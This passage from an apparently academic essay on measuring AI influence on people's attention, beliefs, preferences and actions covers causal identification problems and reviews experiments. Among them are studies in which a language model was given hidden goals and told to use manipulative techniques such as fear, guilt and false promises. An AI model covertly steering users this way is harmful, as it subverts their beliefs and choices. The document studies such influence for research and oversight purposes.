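In the story, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or the bullet hits his shoulder and the democracy survives. Where the bullet lands is unrelated to the country's region or religion, so readers have little reason to change their minds about either.

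All three versions of the scenario led to the same main conclusion, that people are less willing to use force against a democracy. So a fat-handed intervention can still get the direction of an effect right, but its cause remains open to dispute. *Separate but Unequal* (2024) argues that the word "democracy" makes people assume the country is white, and that this explains their reluctance to attack it. Other political scientists disagree.

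The third remedy has limits too. In another experiment, 1,003 people imagined working for a firm that allocated free childcare places by lottery. Winners and losers still formed different beliefs about the firm. One possible reason is that winning suggests the firm had plenty of places, and such a firm is probably generous in other ways. Results from a story about a coup may also apply only to countries prone to coups. Adding details can also make the problem worse. If the scenario says that the country is in the Middle East, calling it a democracy changes beliefs about its religion more than it would without that detail, because democracy and religion are more closely linked there.

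For the congestion charge, an experimenter could describe a storm that either destroys or just misses a bridge that drivers might use to avoid the charging zone. The charge would reduce traffic more without the bridge, and readers would learn nothing about the council from the storm. But a reader might start to worry about her own drive to work, and then the story would change what she wants as well as what she believes.

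### Routes that no experiment can separate

Now suppose that experimenters could solve all these problems and set any state of any reader exactly. Some path-specific effects would still be unidentifiable. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove that this happens whenever the graph contains a variable W, other than the message itself, with three connections:

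- a chosen route leads from the message to W;
- a chosen route leads from W to the outcome;
- an excluded route also leads from W to the outcome.

They call W a **recanting witness**. Calculating the effect along the chosen routes requires using W's value after the new message on one route and its value after the reference message on another. No experiment shows both values for the same person.

In the original petition model, attention affects signing only through belief, so there is no such variable when we ask about the effect through belief. But suppose a reader who dwells on the benefits also remembers the petition. This adds an arrow from attention (T) to signing (Y), so the model now contains T → B → Y, where B is belief, and T → Y. To keep the numbers simple, we assume the message acts only through attention. A reader believes that the charge works exactly when she is attentive, and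 signs exactly when she both believes this and remembers the petition.

Say that 40% of readers are attentive after the neutral message and 70% after the one-sided one. Signatures therefore rise from 40% to 70%. How much of this rise comes from belief alone, if remembering stays as it would have been after the neutral message? Here are two possibilities for 100 readers:

| Readers who are attentive | Case 1 | Case 2 |
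|---|---|---|
| After both messages | 40 | 10 |
| Only after the one-sided message | 30 | 60 |
| Only after the neutral message | 0 | 30 |
| After neither | 30 | 0 |
| **Effect through belief alone** | **0** | **−30** |

Under this comparison, a reader signs only if she would be attentive after both messages, because she needs the belief the one-sided message would give her and the memory the neutral message would give her. In Case 1, 40 readers sign, the same number as after the neutral message. In Case 2, only 10 sign, because the one-sided message keeps 30 readers from forming the belief they would otherwise have had.

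No experiment can tell these cases apart. Each reader gets one message, and the shares of attentive readers are 40% and 70% in both cases. Setting belief or attention directly doesn't help either, because both cases have the same rule for signing. Avin and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their proof. Both models predict the same results for every possible experiment, but the probability of one outcome along the chosen routes is 0 in the first and 1/6 in the second.

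One medical example concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both treatments may affect survival. Experiments can determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT, because in the model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Experiments can't determine the same for antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly.

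Experiments determine the effect if the graph has no recanting witness and the variables share no background factors. In a linear model, they can determine it even when there is a witness. For example, if belief and remembering each added 50 percentage points to a reader's chance of signing, the effect through belief would be 0.5 × 30 = 15 points in both cases.

Leaving attention out of the model hides the problem, because none of the remaining variables, M, B and Y, meets the three conditions. A modeller who then assumed that belief and signing share no background factors would see that all believers sign after the neutral message and that the one-sided message creates 30 more believers. She would report an effect of +30 through belief, which is wrong in both cases.

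The same obstacle can affect the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues to credit an AI for changing users' beliefs but not for changing their preferences. If attention affects both beliefs and preferences, it is a recanting witness, and without further assumptions no experiment on users can determine how much credit the AI deserves.

### When a mental state is not one variable

Each state discussed so far has been a single variable, but trust and wellbeing may not be. Researchers usually measure them by adding up or averaging answers to several questions, and often treat the score as a sign of one underlying quantity that has effects. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) argues that this assumption is often false and can be tested. If all the effects came from one underlying quantity, every item in the questionnaire should be related to later outcomes in proportion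 to how well it reflects that quantity.

One of his examples is social integration. A study of 76,362 nurses combined religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marital status into an index. Those in the highest quarter had a 21% lower rate of new heart disease than those in the lowest. When the researchers examined each component separately, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, but they found no evidence of an association for the others. An intervention to raise "social integration" by introducing people to new friends might therefore not lower their risk of heart disease. Similarly, four of the five items in a standard life satisfaction scale are associated with mortality, but there is effectively no evidence that the fifth is, which asks whether people would change anything if they lived their lives again.

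VanderWeele suggests treating such a score as a treatment that comes in many versions. Each version is a more specific state of the person, and several versions can produce the same score. The estimated effect of having score a rather than a* then describes an imaginary trial:

```
average outcome if each person gets a version drawn at random
     from similar people with score a
− average outcome if each person gets a version drawn at random
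     from similar people with score a*
```

"Similar" people share the background characteristics that the study controls for. The interpretation requires that, given these characteristics, nothing else confounds the effect of the versions on the outcome. It also requires that the score carry no further information about the outcome once we know the version. The interpretation resembles the projected abstractions of the third section, which also average over the natural mix of states behind a coarse value.

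The imaginary trial gives the number a meaning, but one that is hard to use. Researchers seldom know all the versions, so they can't say exactly what the trial compares, and they couldn't run it. They also have trouble judging whether something confounds the versions' effects. And the question depends on which characteristics they control for. If a study of social integration controls for marital status, for example, marriage is no longer one of the ways to reach a higher score.

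Scores are easier to use as outcomes than as causes. If we care equally about each item in a wellbeing questionnaire, we can randomise an assistant's messages and measure their effect on the average. Problems arise if we then claim, for example, that the assistant made people work harder *by* raising their wellbeing. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* adds that different types of ambiguous intervention need different treatment, so a variable that is unsuitable in one study may be suitable in another.

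### Working with what an experimenter can set

Even when experiments can't determine an effect exactly, we may still be able to put useful bounds on it. In the attention example, the effect through belief lies between −30 and 0, so belief alone did not increase the number of signatures. If we also assume that the one-sided message never makes anyone less attentive, Case 1 is the only possibility and the effect is exactly 0.

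Simulation removes the obstacle, but only for simulated people. A researcher can send the same simulated reader both messages with the same random draws, and can change the reader's belief without changing anything else. This can show whether a method for measuring influence would work if readers followed the simulation's equations. Finding out whether real readers follow them requires evidence from people.

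With real readers, an experimenter can try to fix a mediator by giving everyone the same information about it. Dafoe and colleagues discuss such a design by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen. If a traffic forecast convinced every reader that the charge would work, the message could no longer affect signing by changing that belief. Any remaining difference in signatures would be the direct effect with belief held at 1, which was 10 points in the first section's example.

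But the forecast has to affect belief alone, the same assumption that failed in the survey about democracies. An experiment on racial discrimination shows how this assumption can partly fail. Participants judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya, and some also saw a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker. The rating reduced the differences in what participants assumed about the applicants, but their beliefs about whether an applicant had grown up poor or would soon have another child still differed by name.

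Woodward recommends combining interventions. A gene might contribute to depression directly through brain chemistry, and also through behaviour that leads to stressful situations. If therapists teach patients to avoid those situations, any remaining effect of the gene must come through brain chemistry. Woodward says this approach works in many cases but not all, and that separating the routes from observational data alone requires very strong assumptions. *Causal inference* (2025) argues more optimistically that observational data can also support causal claims. For the assistant, we would combine interventions by varying the message while holding belief fixed, then varying it while holding preference fixed. A recanting witness would still prevent us from working out some path-specific effects.

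Another approach is to divide up the message instead of intervening on the reader's mental states. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that requires no intervention on the mediator, so that future randomised trials can test its claims. The theory splits the treatment into components that act along different routes. Suppose the one-sided message consists of arguments, which affect only belief, and a photograph of a quiet street, which affects only preference. An experimenter could send the arguments with a neutral photograph to measure the path-specific effect through belief, which was 15 points in the first section's example. However, real arguments may also change what people want.

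It may be unclear what counts as an intervention on one state. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) argues that the usual definition is circular. An action counts as an intervention on belief alone if it affects other states only through belief. To check this, we already have to know which states affect which, and that is what we wanted to learn from the intervention. The paper compares this to a box with several dials and knobs. If the dials show voltages, we may be able to open the box and follow the wires from each knob. For more abstract quantities, there may be no physical connections to trace.

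Sometimes changing one variable alone is impossible by definition. The hours a person spends on all her activities in a day add up to 24, so she can't exercise more without doing less of something else. If a fitness assistant persuades her to exercise for an extra hour and her health improves, the benefit may come partly from working less. Attention has the same problem if we measure it as shares, because a reader who gives a larger share to the benefits of the charge must give less to everything else.

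Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an easy way out, which is to treat only the knobs as variables we can intervene on. For the news assistant, the knob is the message. We can randomise it and measure its total effects on attention, belief, preference and signing, without claiming that any of these affects another. This also avoids the problem with the democracy survey. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015), in *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, point out that unintended inferences are not a problem when the question is about the effect of presenting a fact, because they are part of that effect.

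But we then give up on explaining what happens inside the box. If the message raises belief, preference and signatures together, we can't say whether correcting the belief later would lead readers to withdraw their signatures. Janzing and Garrido Mejia therefore prefer to start from a set of elementary actions and define the causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism. Whether belief affects preference would then depend partly on which actions we call elementary.

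Estimating a total effect is enough for some rules about AI systems. A regulator could limit the total effect of an assistant's messages on readers' preferences, provided that someone can measure those preferences. But a rule against gaining signatures *by changing* preferences would require separating the effect through preferences from the effect through other routes, which takes additional assumptions.

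## What do experiments find when they measure several human states?

Researchers have measured the total effects of AI systems on people's attention, beliefs, preferences and actions. The same system often has a clear effect on one of these and no detectable effect on another. A null result may mean that the AI had no effect, that the study had too few participants to detect one, or that the measure couldn't register the change.

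### Policies, investments and supplements

One study that measured both beliefs and actions comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They tested the language model Gemini 3 Pro on decisions about public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

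- **Explicit steering:** they talked for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Static cards:** they read short prewritten arguments and didn't talk to an AI. This was the control condition, but the cards also favoured one side.

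Participants then gave their view again. Akbulut and colleagues turned the two answers into one of two yes-or-no measures, depending on where the participant started. People who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as having *flipped* if they crossed 50. People who began at 50 or on the same side counted as having a *strengthened* belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

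Participants could then make two kinds of commitment. The in-principle commitment was to sign a petition (policy) or ask to talk to an adviser (finance and health). The monetary commitment was to give up part of a bonus for a donation (policy), stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy (finance), or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement (health). The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

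The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts, and marks the differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Cards (%) | Non-explicit (%) | Explicit (%) | Significant difference from cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 | Both higher |
| Flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 | Both higher |
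| Signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 | Both higher |
| Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 | Neither |
| **Finance:** strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 | Both higher |
| Flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 | Both higher |
| Asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 | Neither |
| Staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 | Both higher |
| **Health:** strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 | Non-explicit lower |
| Flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 | Explicit higher |
| Asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 | Neither |
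| Paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 | Neither |

Recording only monetary commitments would show an influence in finance but not in policy, and recording only in-principle commitments would show the opposite. In health, the results differ even between the two belief measures. Compared with the cards, non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs and explicit steering flipped more.

The study may have been too small to detect an effect on donations. The odds of donating (the number who donated divided by the number who didn't) and the odds of signing the petition were both 1.25 times as high under non-explicit steering as after the cards. Only the petition result was significant, because donations were rarer, which made their estimate less precise. The data are consistent with anything from no increase in donations to an increase of about 5 percentage points. An experiment would need about 2,800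 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the observed increase of 2.5 points, and this one had about 1,200.

The null results for actions in health may also be due to how actions were measured. The measure records whether a participant paid for a trial of whichever supplement she ended up preferring, but not which supplement it was. Suppose the AI persuades her to switch from a fast-acting sleeping tablet to a gentler one, and she pays for the gentler one. If she would otherwise have paid for the fast-acting one, her recorded action is the same. By the data-processing inequality, merging the two purchases into one value can hide influence but cannot create it. A record of which supplement people paid for might have shown an effect.

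The same issue affects the increase in finance. Participants could stake their bonus on whatever strategy they had chosen, so the increase shows that talking to the AI made people more willing to bet on their own decision, but not that they bet on the fund the AI recommended. For the petition measure, by contrast, participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and only signatures on petitions that matched the AI's goal counted. Someone who still disagreed with the AI couldn't add to the count, so some of the increase in signatures may reflect the increase in flipped beliefs.

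The "belief" measures also cover several states. The scale recorded support for a proposal in policy, a preference between two products in health, and how to split money between two funds for the most profit in finance. Only the finance measure is close to what the petition model calls a belief (B), which is what the reader thinks the charge would do. Part of the difference between the three domains could therefore come from measuring beliefs in one and preferences in the others.

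### The comparison with the cards

The cards are the reference action in all these results, and they were much more persuasive in some domains than others. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the health participants who started neutral or on the cards' side, but only 17% of those in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more convincing because they took the form of focus-group reviews. They also note that participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had.

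The lower figure for non-explicit steering in health therefore means that the model strengthened fewer beliefs than a set of one-sided reviews did. The model may still have influenced beliefs, but testing this would require a further group who read nothing or read something balanced.

Country comparisons have a similar limitation because they combined people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, people in India committed themselves more often, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These results show that populations differ in how readily they sign or pay after reading one-sided material, but not whether the AI's own effect differs between countries.

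### Manipulative techniques and their success

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people. A second language model checked each reply in the policy experiments for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and attempts to blame another group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But the two conditions didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in the policy experiments. Explicit steering would therefore seem far more worrying than non-explicit steering if researchers counted manipulative cues, but about equally worrying if they counted flipped beliefs.

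This result is also somewhat imprecise. Explicit steering flipped 49% of the participants who began on the opposite side, and non-explicit steering flipped 46%. Allowing for chance, the extra cues could have lowered that rate by about 3 points or raised it by about 9. Outside policy, explicit steering did better in three comparisons, on strengthened beliefs in finance and on both belief measures in health. It is unclear whether cues explain those differences, because the researchers counted cues only in policy.

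Individual cues also had mixed associations with success. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations within conversations, so they may not reflect the cues' effects. For example, a model might appeal to guilt only after a participant has resisted its other arguments, so guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little. The judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen for its difficult cases. Its mistakes tend to weaken any correlation between cues and outcomes.

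Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. This rating bears on covertness, which the petition models in the second section left out. In policy, the average was 3.7 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering, so people on average leaned towards calling the chatbot balanced even though it had instructions to argue for one side in both conditions. In health, where the chatbot was least persuasive, the averages were 2.5 and 2.6 respectively.

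### What a yes-or-no measure of belief misses

Both DeepMind belief measures discard much of what the 0–100 scale recorded. A participant who moves from 10 to 49 after talking to a model that supports a policy hasn't flipped, and she can't count as strengthened because she started out opposed to the policy. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 has flipped. Among people who already agree, moving from 60 to 79 doesn't count as strengthening, but moving from 90 to 95 does.

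In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, the 2025 experiment mentioned in the first section, 304 participants in the United States checked factual claims and judged opinions. They set a slider between 0% and 100%, read an AI response, and set the slider again. The responses varied in level of detail and in how confident they sounded. The researchers calculated two measures from the same answers. *Belief switch* is whether a person changed sides, and *belief shift* is how far the person moved towards or away from the AI's position.

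The binary measure missed cases where the AI strengthened or weakened a belief without reversing it. In the opinion task, the AI supported the participant's first view in about half the trials, and in those a count of switches could not detect any movement towards the AI.

How influential a response appeared also depended on the measure. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone produced the largest belief shifts and the most switches. Highly confident answers also increased belief shift, but they were less effective at making people switch sides. Recording only switches would have underestimated the effect of a confident tone on people's beliefs.

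A surprisingly large number of participants moved against the AI's position. Many of them had misunderstood which side the AI was on, which the researchers learned by also asking participants what position the AI had taken. Without that question, these shifts could have looked like resistance. To distinguish readers who reject an argument from readers who misread it, a model needs a variable for what the reader thought the message said, in addition to variables for the message and the belief.

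A coarse measure can also agree with a fine one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on British policy issues, again on a 0–100 scale. In the first study, the AI moved people about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI also did better on the coarser measure of whether people switched sides. Of the people who initially disagreed with the position they heard, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of humans.

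Even a 0–100 scale limits how much change a study can record. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed and 3.7 points among those who started out relatively favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, even if the conversation makes her far more committed.

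They also limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, and compared it with debaters who had trained against it. The difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), so any remaining advantage was small compared with the 4.1 points by which the unrestricted AI beat the same debaters. This suggests that the amount of information an AI supplies, which a count of manipulative cues doesn't record, matters a great deal.

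### Donations and other actions

In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action with real consequences, giving money to Save the Children. AI systems and 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to donate. The canvassers held 1,020 conversations in total. The AI systems were more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations.

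This experiment gave the AI a different task from the DeepMind study, which may explain why their donation results seem to conflict. In the DeepMind study, the model argued about a policy, and the participant then had a chance to donate to an organisation working on it. The argument could affect the donation only indirectly, for example by making the participant care more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were trying to raise the donation itself. The comparison also differed, since their result is relative to canvassers and doesn't show how much people would have given with no conversation.

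The donation result doesn't show that changing people's attitudes changes their actions either. The canvassers argued about political issues in one experiment and raised money in another, so the researchers never measured how a single conversation affected both attitudes and donations. An AI could be good at the two tasks for different reasons.

Sometimes researchers measure both an action and the belief that seems most likely to explain it, and find that the belief does not fully explain the action. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this with 1,305 participants and a game based on Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, participants see two boxes. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The contents are already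 fixed when she chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

In the larger of two experiments with this game, 42–45% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random process had filled the box. No AI had actually made any predictions. In the two experiments combined, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by about 3.4.

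The label also affected beliefs. People estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% and the random process's at about 50%, although nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. But among participants who heard about the AI, those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates. Few said they chose an option because they preferred it. Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI changed how people reasoned. Some treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, so taking only Box B seemed to go with finding $3 in it.

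In a causal model without a variable for how the person reasons, this influence would appear as a direct arrow from the AI to the action. The evidence for such a variable is only suggestive. Participants gave their accuracy estimates after choosing, and in one version of the experiment the difference between the two groups' estimates was fairly close to significant (p = 0.08), so a small difference in belief may have gone undetected.

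Another experiment repeated the game over five rounds with feedback. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, the share who took only one fell over the rounds, but people's average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed about the same. In the last round, 31% still took only one box and gave up the dollar. A researcher who asked only about beliefs would again have missed the change in behavior.

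### What people see and what they think

Social media experiments let researchers compare attention and attitudes, because platforms can record what each person sees and how long they stay. Researchers at Meta and independent academics ran several such experiments around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in reverse chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

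The participants' political attitudes did not measurably change. In two related experiments, researchers reduced either the content people saw from like-minded sources or the number of reshared posts they saw. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that neither change reduced polarised attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, summarises all three experiments in the same way. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the experiments showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

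Whether these changes to the feed influenced people depends on which human states we count, because they had a large effect on exposure but no detectable effect on attitudes. These results don't settle whether the algorithm affects attitudes. People in these experiments had already used the platforms, and Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a summary of later research, points out that the earlier studies couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped their views. If it had, and those views persist, switching it off temporarily would change little.

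An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, supports this possibility. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample of 4,965 included people who had been using each kind of feed. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made people's opinions more conservative. Those who switched it on became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

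Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people following conservative activists because of the algorithm and continuing to follow them after it is switched off. The list of accounts a person follows is therefore a mediator that outlasts the intervention. A model without it would wrongly predict that switching the algorithm off undoes the effect of switching it on.

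The answer also depends on which political attitudes researchers measure. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than the other). A researcher who measured only these two would conclude that the algorithm had no political influence, even though it changed which issues people cared about. Party identity may change too slowly for a seven-week study to detect, or the algorithm may not affect it.

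Some changes to a feed can alter affective polarisation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. Moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party further up the feed increased affective polarisation, and moving them down reduced it. "Changing the feed" is therefore an ambiguous intervention. Switching to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out, so the null result for chronological feeds doesn't carry over to a change that targets hostile posts.

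*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) measured the widest set of outcomes, in a field experiment with 9,386 social media users whom survey companies recruited in 2024. It tested five ways of ranking posts, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation, and specified ten main outcomes in advance. Three outcomes changed significantly, namely polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time spent there. The other seven, including empathy between groups, support for partisan violence, mental health and political knowledge, did not.

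Measuring ten outcomes makes a study less likely to miss the one that changed, but it also makes false positives more likely. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% even if nothing changed. Researchers can use a stricter threshold to correct for this, but then they are more likely to miss small effects. If seven of the ten outcomes show no significant change, that is therefore weaker evidence of no effect than the same results would be from separate studies designed to test each one.

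### Real conversations without a control group

Experiments last minutes or weeks, and their participants know they are being studied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment and sorted it by the state it affects.

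One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her *beliefs* by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could distort her *values* by pressuring her into ranking economic growth above nature when she doesn't really think so. Or it could distort her *actions* by drafting a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her views.

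The researchers first rated each conversation's potential for such effects. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They then looked for evidence that a distortion had actually happened:

| State | Evidence required | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user says she holds a false belief more firmly, or has acted on one, because of the conversation | 0.048% |
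| Actions | She did something because of the AI, and regrets it or says it didn't reflect her own judgement | 0.018% |
| Values | She adopted a value because of the AI, and later regrets or rejects it because of the AI's influence | None found |

The rules for counting distorted beliefs, actions and values are not equally strict, so their rates are hard to compare. Claude appears to distort beliefs more often than actions, and never values. But the rule for values requires the user to feel regret, which the rule for beliefs does not. Someone who was happy with the new values Claude had given her could not be counted as having distorted values.

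A small sample doesn't explain the zero for values, since even a rate of 0.001% would have produced about 15 cases in 1.5 million conversations. Users may rarely reject a value in the same conversation where they adopted it, and the researchers couldn't follow them from one conversation to the next. Conversations can meet the rule, however. The researchers report ratings for conversations with distorted values in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, so their classifier must have found some there.

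For values and actions, the classifier's instructions include a "causal link requirement". The user must explicitly attribute the change or regret to something the AI said or did in that conversation. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would count, but "I made a terrible decision last week" or regret about a friend's advice would not. If the link is unclear, the classifier must answer "unknown" or "no".

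This rule relies on the person's own explanation instead of comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so it can be wrong in either direction. A user who would have sent an angry email anyway may blame the AI for it, and a user whom the AI did influence may never notice. The but-for test from the first section would exclude the first user and include the second, but nobody can apply it here because no comparable user had the same conversation with a different AI.

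Sharma and colleagues think their figures probably underestimate how often disempowerment happens, since people often don't return to a conversation to report regret. That is plausible, but it assumes that the classifier raises few false alarms. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 5,000 would produce a rate of 0.02%, slightly more than the total rate they report for actions. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and that the rates aren't precise.

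Users' ratings also differ between the three states. In the sample of rated conversations, those with distorted actions or values received far fewer positive ratings than average, which is unsurprising because the rules look for regret. Those with distorted beliefs received more positive ratings than average. A company that used ratings to detect harmful influence would tend to notice the cases users regret, and might train its assistant to produce more false beliefs that users don't regret.

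## What should decide the choice of variables and level?

The studies in the last section found influence on some states and not on others, partly because their designers chose different states to measure. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) accepts that researchers who start with different variables will often disagree about what causes what in the same system. But he argues that some variables are better choices than others, and defends several criteria for choosing them.

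### Variables that behave well under intervention

One criterion is that we should know what it would mean to set a variable and what would follow. Another is that we can set each variable independently of the others, so that every combination of values is possible. Woodward also favours variables with strong and stable relations between them. McDonald explains in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that a relation is more stable the more changes in background conditions it survives.

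Attention meets some of these criteria. An experimenter can raise a reader's attention to the benefits of the congestion charge by putting them at the top of the message. Shares of attention are not independent, as the seventh section explained, but the seconds a reader spends on benefits and on costs can be, at least if the reader has time to spare. The relation between attention and belief may also be unstable. Dwelling on good arguments for the charge makes a reader more likely to believe it would work, but bad arguments may have the opposite effect.

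Total trust is an unclear target because it merges calibrated and uncritical trust. Splitting it into two variables solves that problem, but the effect of uncritical trust on accuracy still depends on the assistant. In the third section, uncritical trust raised accuracy with one assistant and lowered it with the other. To get a stable relation between uncritical trust and accuracy, we would have to add a variable for how often the assistant's unsupported claims are true, which describes the AI rather than the reader.

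The belief that the charge would reduce traffic is strongly related to signing, but only among readers who want less traffic, so a model also needs a variable for that preference. Anyone who believes the charge would cut traffic by at least 20% must also believe it would cut traffic by at least 10%, so these can't be two independent variables, but they can be values of one variable for the size of the expected cut. "It would reduce traffic" and "it would raise money" need separate variables, because a reader can believe both. The belief is weakest as a clear target for intervention, because almost anything that convinces a reader of it also changes her other beliefs.

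The criteria can conflict. A combined score for "support for the charge" would probably predict signing better than belief alone, but there are many ways to raise that score, and they would have different later effects. That may be acceptable for forecasting signatures, but probably not for designing the assistant.

### Neither too specific nor too general

The criteria so far don't settle how finely to describe a state. **Proportionality** is the demand that a cause be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea with the example of Sophie, a pigeon who pecks only at red things. When she pecks at a scarlet paint chip, the question is whether she does so because it is scarlet or because it is red.

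In Woodward's version, which McDonald defends, both colour variables are causally relevant, but changes in the cause should correspond to changes in the effect. Every change between "red" and "not red" changes whether Sophie pecks. If the variable lists every shade, a change from taupe to cyan doesn't affect whether she pecks, so the variable contains irrelevant detail.

The same reasoning applies to the reader:

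- **Belief:** If she signs whenever her confidence that the charge would work is above 0.5, her exact confidence is too specific. If only readers who are strongly for the claim sign, "for or against" is too general.
- **Trust:** The sum of calibrated and uncritical trust is proportional to accuracy under the third section's first equation. Under the second equation, their difference is.
- **Attention:** If all that matters for her belief is whether she dwells mainly on the benefits, a record of every second she spends on each sentence is too specific.

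So proportionality can recommend a level of description only once we have chosen an effect, and it may recommend different levels for different effects.

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects that the criterion allows bad variables. A colour variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, seems as proportional as "red or not red", because every change between them changes whether Sophie pecks. McDonald replies that a variable must also be exhaustive, meaning it covers every relevant possibility. A paint chip could be beige, so scarlet and cyan aren't enough, unless the chip comes from a factory that makes only those two colours.

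Many experiments on AI influence resemble that factory. If participants can get only one of two fixed messages, a variable with the values "neutral" and "one-sided" covers every message they could get. When the assistant writes its own messages, those two texts are a tiny part of what it might send. The experiment may show that one text persuades more people than the other without showing whether its one-sidedness, its statistics or its tone made the difference.

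Another objection is that proportionality makes ordinary causal claims false. Socrates died from drinking hemlock, but he would also have died from eating it. If causes must be proportional, drinking hemlock is too specific to be the cause of his death, and the cause is consuming it. McDonald answers that in the ordinary claim, the only alternative to drinking hemlock is taking no poison at all. Critics point out that people agree about such examples even though nobody has told them the alternatives. McDonald replies that listeners infer the alternatives as they do in any conversation, by assuming that the speaker has mentioned what is relevant.

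Her reply defends the strong claim that nothing is a genuine cause unless it is proportional. Other philosophers treat proportionality only as a guide to good explanations. This weaker view is enough for choosing variables, and it lets us say that the message caused a reader to sign even if a phone call with the same arguments would also have led them to sign.

### Beliefs or brain activity

Everything the assistant does to a reader's beliefs involves her brain, so one might expect a model of neurons to be better than a model of beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that the higher level is often the right one for explaining actions. He calls a mental state a difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

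1. Without the mental state, the person would not perform the action.
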